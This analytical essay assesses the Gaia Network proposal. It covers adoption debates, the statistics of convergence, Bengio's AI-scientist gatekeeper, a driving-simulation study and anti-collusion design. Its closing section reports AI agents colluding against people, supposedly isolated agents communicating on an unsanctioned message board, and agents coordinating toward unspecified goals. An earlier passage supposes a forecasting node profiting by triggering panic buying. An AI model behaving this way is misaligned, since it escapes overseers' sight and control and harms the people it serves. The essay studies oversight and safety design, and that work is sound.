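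Dalrymple did have a plan for institutions, but it was demanding. In the timetable Kolly and Segerie published, AI companies would formally commit to the plan in late 2024 or 2025, and by 2028 at the latest. An international consortium would be building the system by 2029, and it would have to settle who counted as a stakeholder and how much bargaining power each had. In 2026 Dalrymple himself concluded that the world would not coordinate in this way. Kaufmann and Leventov were therefore right to doubt the political side of the plan, although they had worried about economic institutions and he was thinking of an arms race.

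Farmers would join the Gaia Network for better forecasts, scientists for credit and funding, and companies for profit. Kaufmann calls AI safety a "fringe benefit" of these motives. Appealing to them is a good way to start a network, but it doesn't explain how the network would restrain a company that makes more money by staying outside it. Leventov commented under the first post that safety would require as much economic activity as possible to happen on the network. He acknowledged that this might be a tough political challenge, but thought it a smaller one than replacing much of the current economic system, which Dalrymple's plan seemed to require.

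The first post makes the role of decision engines, the network's planning software, seem more familiar than it sounds. It compares them to regulators that could tell businesses to change their models, as a financial regulator tells banks to change how they model risk. The engines could also sometimes break up organisations by force and create new ones. Governments already have such powers, but handing any of them to software on a shared network would take new laws and a lot of public trust. The Gaia Network can start without new institutions, but in this form it would eventually need some.

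### The dispute over adoption

A LessWrong reader whom Kaufmann addressed as Steven found the first post very confusing. He pointed out that people could already build the tools it described, such as software that recommends investments or decides when to store energy, without the Gaia Network. He asked for a story about a specific person facing a specific cost, and how the network would remove it. He offered "bonus points" if a real developer confirmed that the cost was a central problem.

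Leventov conceded that a network with few models would offer its first members little or no advantage. He preferred that start-ups build separate applications first and agree on a shared protocol once they were large enough that exchanging information was clearly worthwhile. The protocol would save them from negotiating each connection separately. His example was the nutrition start-up with data to sell to hedge funds.

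Kaufmann answered from his company's experience with farming and land restoration. Donors and carbon credit buyers want to know why a program assumes that a hectare captured a certain amount of carbon this year, or why it recommends soybeans in rotation with alfalfa instead of maize alone. He said existing products were closed and couldn't give trustworthy answers while keeping the farmer's data private. The first farmers on the network would get such answers from models based on published research. Their results would improve the estimates for later farmers, and any remaining uncertainty would give scientists a reason to run experiments. Kaufmann said a pilot had validated the first two of these steps.

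This is a real drawback, and Kaufmann's answer deserves at least part of the bonus. However, one company with open models and a reliable auditor could provide most of the first benefit. The network becomes necessary at the second step, when one farm's results improve another farm's estimates. Kaufmann gave no figures for how much that happened in the pilot. Leventov's data seller needs a marketplace, which is much more modest than a shared model of the world.

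Agustín Covarrubias raised a broader objection in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the primer. After spending about two hours on both posts, he said he would be very surprised if the project spread beyond a few niche users. He argued that it would have to change how people plan, fund and publish science, and then persuade businesses and individuals to rely on a complicated system, before advanced AI arrived. He wrote that few scientists know Bayesian methods well and fewer want to use them, and he asked why companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would adopt the system. The proposal reminded him of cryptocurrency projects that promise to transform society but have little idea how to do it.

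Leventov said he was "in complete agreement" about the ambition, the low odds of success and the low chances of uptake. He called the cold start a huge problem, since the first users are hard to attract to something that becomes useful only with many users. But he argued that later users would be much easier to convince than the first few, and that early adopters could benefit from better models before any network existed. If enough companies used such models, the gains from connecting them would be so large that something like the Gaia Network would emerge "pretty much 'by default'". The AGI companies might come to believe that the approach was safe, or economic pressure might force them to join. He added that every AI safety plan faces the same question of whether those companies would adopt it.

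Leventov also asked whether Covarrubias should be even more sceptical of Dalrymple's plan. Covarrubias said he was, though the plan's vagueness made it harder to judge. He withdrew his comparison with cryptocurrency as a weak point, and found it "decently convincing" that a project could address both AI safety and wider problems of cooperation without being a solution in search of a problem. He did not accept that the network would emerge by default, because he thought the claim relied on too many hidden premises, and he still didn't "feel very good about the overall feasibility". He wrote that a convincing early product might change his mind. Kaufmann asked what evidence from such a product would change it, and the thread ends there.

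Covarrubias made the stronger case. Dalrymple's plan was even less likely to succeed, but that is no evidence that the Gaia Network would. The emergence argument also leaves out what a company might lose by sharing. A seed company whose model predicts yields better than its rivals' may earn more by keeping the model private, even if everyone would be better off with a common pool. The network is supposed to solve this by paying contributors, but its designers have not finished the pricing system. If companies connected their models without that system, they might well use private contracts, which would give outsiders little of the transparency that the safety argument depends on.

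### After January 2024

The first post listed a complete paper, an engineering roadmap and a research roadmap as "coming soon". None of the three seems to have appeared. The closest thing to the complete paper is the unfinished working paper on the design.

The 2025 paper by Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues followed up on one part of the safety case. But the Gaia Lab's protocol was still a plan in July 2025, and there seems to be no public record from 2026 of a working network, a new pilot or a roadmap.

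## Whether it would find the truth and make AI safer

Kaufmann and Leventov give two reasons in *Gaia Network* to expect the network to find the truth. First, if people can filter out or ignore bad contributions, its knowledge will converge on the truth. As nodes keep sharing their updates, later observations and experiments eventually correct every error that matters in practice. Second, the more true knowledge the network holds, the easier it becomes to spot bad contributions, however many there are. They call this a heuristic argument and say the evidence for it is still indirect.

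### Whether the two claims support each other

The network needs a working filter to build up good knowledge, and it needs good knowledge to filter easily. Many real processes reinforce themselves this way, so the circularity isn't a fallacy in itself, but it can make the network's knowledge worse as well as better. Suppose 101 independent sources report whether a seed treatment works, and nodes trust the majority. If each source is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. At 40%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and nodes will then rate the honest minority as unreliable. Kaufmann and Leventov expect people to adopt the network if it is "even moderately useful and trustworthy", but they don't estimate how trustworthy it would have to be at the start.

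Something outside the loop has to push it in the right direction. Harvests can do that, since a farmer doesn't have to trust anyone to notice that a yield estimate was wrong. The argument is fairly convincing for quantities that many people measure often and for their own use, but much weaker for the carbon stored in a remote forest, where the only measurements may come from the person selling the carbon credits.

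The claim that filtering still takes few resources against "arbitrarily large amounts of contamination" is too strong. If a filter passes every honest study and catches 99% of fakes, then with one fake for every honest study, about 1% of what gets through is fake. With a thousand fakes for every honest study, 91% is fake. AI has made plausible fake studies very easy to write, so a thousand to one is conceivable. Kaufmann and Leventov compare the network to an immune system that grows stronger with each threat it meets, but a filter can learn only from fakes that someone has recognised.

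Kaufmann and Leventov also rely on the network's permanent records. Bad models can't overwrite good ones, so nodes can go back, lower the weight of a bad study and recompute what depended on it. This would improve on scientific journals, where a retraction doesn't correct the papers that cited the retracted work. It needs a complete record of which study used which prior, though, and it can't reverse decisions people have already acted on, such as planting a crop. Kaufmann and Leventov say that open-source software works for the same reasons. But an open-source project has maintainers who decide what goes in, and its users can run the code to see whether it works, whereas nobody can test a forecast of food security in 2040 so quickly.

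### What the theorems require

Some results in statistics support part of the argument. Blackwell and Dubins, in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), proved that two Bayesians who watch the same stream of data will almost surely come to make nearly the same predictions about the rest of it, as long as neither rules out anything the other thinks possible. If neither has ruled out the process that generates the data, their predictions will also become accurate.

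The Gaia Network meets these conditions only partly. Its nodes receive different data and exchange conclusions, so there is no common stream. If they did share one and it included false reports, two nodes could agree perfectly about what people will report next and both be wrong about the fields. Nodes can also rule things out by accident. Kaufmann and Leventov acknowledge in a footnote that a probability of exactly zero or one is a "belief singularity" that no evidence can shift, and that a model with too rigid a structure has such certainties built in. They propose using other models to assess which model suits which context.

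Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) shows that when every available model is wrong, the posterior concentrates, under suitable conditions, on the models closest to the process that generated the data, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a new maize strain yields 24 points more on good soil and 4 points more on poor soil, but every model on the network assumes one gain for all soils. With 400 trials split equally between the soils, and an s.d. of 4 assumed for each trial, the network's estimate would be 14 (s.d. 0.2), although no field in the data has that gain. More trials split the same way would shrink the s.d. but leave the estimate near 14.

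Another obstacle is that the network is meant to answer causal questions, which observational data alone may not settle. Bengio points out in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that several causal models can fit even an infinite amount of observational data equally well. Experiments can tell these models apart, so the network's accuracy would depend on people paying for the right experiments as well as sharing what they already know.

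### Double counting and trapped priors

Honest nodes can also mislead each other by passing on the same evidence more than once. In the maize study, counting the network's prior twice moved the answer from 11 (s.d. 2.8) to 10 (s.d. 2.3). If the prior reached the geneticist's node nine times by different routes, the answer would be 8.6 (s.d. 1.3). If the true gain were 14, that answer would be more than four standard deviations too low.

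Kaufmann notes that as more studies join a pool, each new one changes it less. This would happen whether the network was approaching the truth or kept reusing a few old studies. Shrinking updates are therefore poor evidence of convergence unless the nodes track where each number came from.

Kaufmann and Leventov themselves list as an open question whether message passing, in which each node sends summaries of its beliefs to its neighbours, is enough for the network to assign credit well and learn better models without falling into trapped priors. A trapped prior is a belief so strong that its holder explains away the evidence against it. They suggest that the network may need a richer way of assigning credit.

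The network's own trust models could create this problem. Suppose a node estimates the gain at 8 (s.d. 1) and assumes that 5% of reports are bogus, with bogus figures equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. If a report of 25 (s.d. 4) arrives, the node will calculate a 96% probability that it is bogus, and may lower its trust in the farmer who sent it. If the gain really is 25, a node that throws out each such report will never correct its estimate. A node that kept the reports and reassessed them together would accept them as genuine after about a dozen. The permanent records make the second approach possible, but somebody has to program the nodes to do this, and the recalculation could take a lot of computation on a network with hundreds of millions of nodes.

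Kaufmann and Leventov would let the network grow, monitor its truthfulness, and recommend it for important decisions only once the evidence was good, so nobody would have to rely on the argument alone. This is sensible, and it makes the gaps in the argument less worrying for farming. But for AI safety, the most important decisions may be ones with no track record to monitor.

### Bengio's AI scientist

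Kaufmann's safety argument builds on the work of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio proposed an "AI scientist", a probabilistic model of the world that would serve as a gatekeeper for AI agents: it would predict the effects of each high-stakes action and block those that were too risky. In a February 2024 essay, Bengio proposed rejecting an action if there is any hypothesis H for which

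P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold

Here H is an explanation of how the world works, a is the proposed action, c is the context and D is the data. The left-hand side is the plausibility of H given the data, multiplied by the probability that the action causes harm if H is true.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into theorems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). In one version, the gatekeeper finds the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and estimated harm, then uses that hypothesis's estimate of harm. In the dam example, the model with 90% of the weight has a product of 0.09% and the model with 10% has a product of 0.3%, so the gatekeeper uses the second model's flood risk of 3% and rejects the plan. A crank theory with a weight of one in 100,000 that gives a flood a probability of 100% has a product of only 0.001%, so it doesn't affect the decision.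 Under Dalrymple's worst-case rule, the same theory would block the plan if it got into the set.

With enough independent data from a stable source, this estimate will be at least as high as the true probability of harm. For data that shift over time, Bengio and colleagues prove a version that checks a set of plausible theories and holds only with a chosen probability. Both results require the prior to give the true theory some weight. Otherwise, the posterior concentrates on the nearest false theories, as in Berk's result. Bengio and colleagues also tested the gatekeepers on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a payout was too high. The most cautious settings blocked almost every action, while moderate ones performed about as well as averaging over the theories.

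Kaufmann argues that the Gaia Network "qualifies perfectly" as a distributed AI scientist. Decision engines would query the network's models for a picture of the world and how uncertain that picture is, simulate the proposed action, and estimate the probability of each outcome. They would define harm using the preferences and safety constraints that users had already shared for their own purposes. He thinks this supplies every term in Bengio's formula.

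The network is most promising for the context and the data. A gatekeeper judging an irrigation plan would do much better with live models of the farms downstream than with general knowledge of rivers. For the hypotheses, the network's way of pooling is a problem. Suppose one model predicts that a river will peak at 4 metres and another predicts 8, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the flood wall is 7.5 metres high. Averaging the means and standard deviations gives a peak of 6 metres with the same standard deviation, and a 0.1% chance of a flood. If the gatekeeper keeps the two models separate and gives them equal weight, the chance is 42%. The network would still store both posteriors, but a decision engine would have to bypass the pool to use them.

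Bengio considers missing hypotheses the most serious kind of error, because a hypothesis that a model gives almost no probability will rarely be checked. People would use the Gaia Network to publish models of things they need to predict, such as rainfall and demand for maize. Few would have a reason to model an AI system breaking into a power company. Kaufmann sees it as a strength that no part of the design is specific to AI safety, but it's a weakness when the goal is to anticipate harm from AI.

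Harm is also difficult to define. A farm's preferences about its aquifer don't determine what counts as a catastrophe, and people who never joined the network would have no preferences on record. Bengio and colleagues explain a further problem with relying on records of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" make identical predictions as long as the records are right, so accurate data can't separate them. If the recording then fails, the data will favour the wrong theory.

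### Where Bengio's work stands in 2026

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build what he now calls Scientist AI. LawZero has received C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Kaufmann had objected that a central gatekeeper would be extremely expensive and slow to build. Money is now less of an obstacle, but critics in Wiblin's April 2026 interview with Bengio worried that Scientist AI would arrive too late to matter. That worry applies even more to the Gaia Network, which has much less money and no working protocol.

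The design has also moved away from what the network could easily supply. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language and learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Its training must never reward it for what happens as a result of its answers. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers and nothing in the training rewards coordination. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the predictor as a way to monitor other AI systems and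 block harmful actions.

Gaia agents, by contrast, would predict, act and learn in one loop, and earn credit for the effects of their information on other nodes. Because active inference also lets an agent lower its free energy by changing the world, a node that forecast a maize shortage could gain if its forecast set off panic buying. The 2026 safety case also assumes that nobody has selected the data to mislead the predictor, and it covers only a single predictor, leaving groups of interacting ones to future work. An open network of millions of nodes would meet neither condition, so the guarantee would not cover it.

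### A transparent economy

In the first post, Kaufmann and Leventov also argue that the Gaia Network could make AI safer without a complete gatekeeper. If a large part of the economy ran through the network, rogue AI systems would have less room to gather resources and scheme in secret. They credit this to the network's transparency, its resistance to misleading models and its "built-in anti-collusion mechanisms".

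A data centre that used far more electricity than its declared work required would stand out if other nodes could predict its consumption. But the network also promises to keep its users' data private, and a node that publishes only posteriors reveals little about what its owner is doing. To address this, Leventov proposes zero-knowledge computation, cryptography that lets someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. This could prove that the data centre added up its reported total correctly, but it wouldn't reveal a bypassed meter or business done off the network. The anti-collusion mechanisms don't exist yet, according to the same post's appendix.

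### The driving study

The only published experiment on this safety case is the 2025 study by Walters and colleagues. They simulated a highway with twelve test cars and twelve background cars, and set the background cars to change lanes readily. A test car could drive in a "Hotshot" style, tailgating and cutting in to reach its target speed, or a "Defensive" style. In one version, four test cars had gatekeepers and the other eight always drove as Hotshots. In another, all twelve test cars had gatekeepers.

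Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and calculated the risk from expected crashes, unsafe distances and lost speed. It then averaged its result with those of nearby gatekeepers. The car switched to Defensive if the average rose above 2.2 and switched back once it fell below 1.8. The researchers ran each version 1,200 times for up to 80 steps. They did the same for two baselines, one in which all the test cars drove as Hotshots and one in which they all drove defensively.

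The Hotshot baseline was faster than the Defensive one but had far more crashes and a worse overall score. Four gatekeepers reduced crashes only slightly compared with Hotshot. With twelve, the cars crashed about as rarely as the Defensive baseline for the first half of the run, while driving nearly as fast as Hotshots. Around step 25, their overall score was clearly better than either baseline's, but after that they crashed more often than the Defensive cars. Making every car drive defensively all the time would therefore be the best choice if only crashes mattered. But the gatekeepers recovered some of the speed lost to defensive driving, and for most of the run only 10–40% of the test cars were driving defensively.

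This is a reasonable demonstration of switching between two driving styles, but it tests very little of the Gaia Network. The gatekeepers had full information about the traffic, and the researchers assumed that their measure of loss was correct, so they dropped every term for uncertainty from their free energy formula. This left the expected loss over the next ten steps, with later losses counting for less, which an engineer could have used without any theory of free energy. The study doesn't test what a gatekeeper should do when it is unsure. Walters and colleagues suggest that safety-critical systems should use a version of the formula that penalises informative but uncertain futures, whereas the usual version rewards them. That choice could matter a great deal for an AI system that might otherwise experiment.

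The cars also followed fixed rules and couldn't try to fool anyone. Walters and colleagues propose hiding the gatekeeper's preferences from the agent it checks, so that the agent can't learn to exploit them. It's a good idea, but testing it would require an agent that can learn. The gatekeepers shared only risk estimates with their neighbours, and the study included no pooled distributions, trust models or credits.

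### Collusion among AI agents

Kaufmann and Leventov acknowledge that the AI agents on the network might collude against people, but they believe good design could almost rule this out. They say the network embodies, or "is amenable to", six principles for preventing collusion. The principles come from Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued for building AI as many separate services. A network can be amenable to a principle without following it, however, and Kaufmann and Leventov say the principles still need formal proofs.

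Collusion should be harder among many different AI systems, since any of them might refuse to join in or report the others. The Gaia Network would have many agents, but it would also keep moving their beliefs closer together and give them a permanent way to communicate. They would be even more alike if most nodes ran on the same few commercial AI models. Isolating agents from each other is also difficult. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio writes that agents in that year's incidents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

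The network's economy could make this worse. Kaufmann and Leventov point out that open competition between Gaia agents would create stronger pressure to turn them into general AI systems, which would be better able to get around rules against collusion. They accept that this may be an extra risk compared with Dalrymple's plan, and leave open whether to ban such systems from the network. They would limit the spread of general agents by monitoring computing power. Leventov asked in the comments on the primer how monitoring could work once anyone could train a rogue AI on a $1,000 chip.
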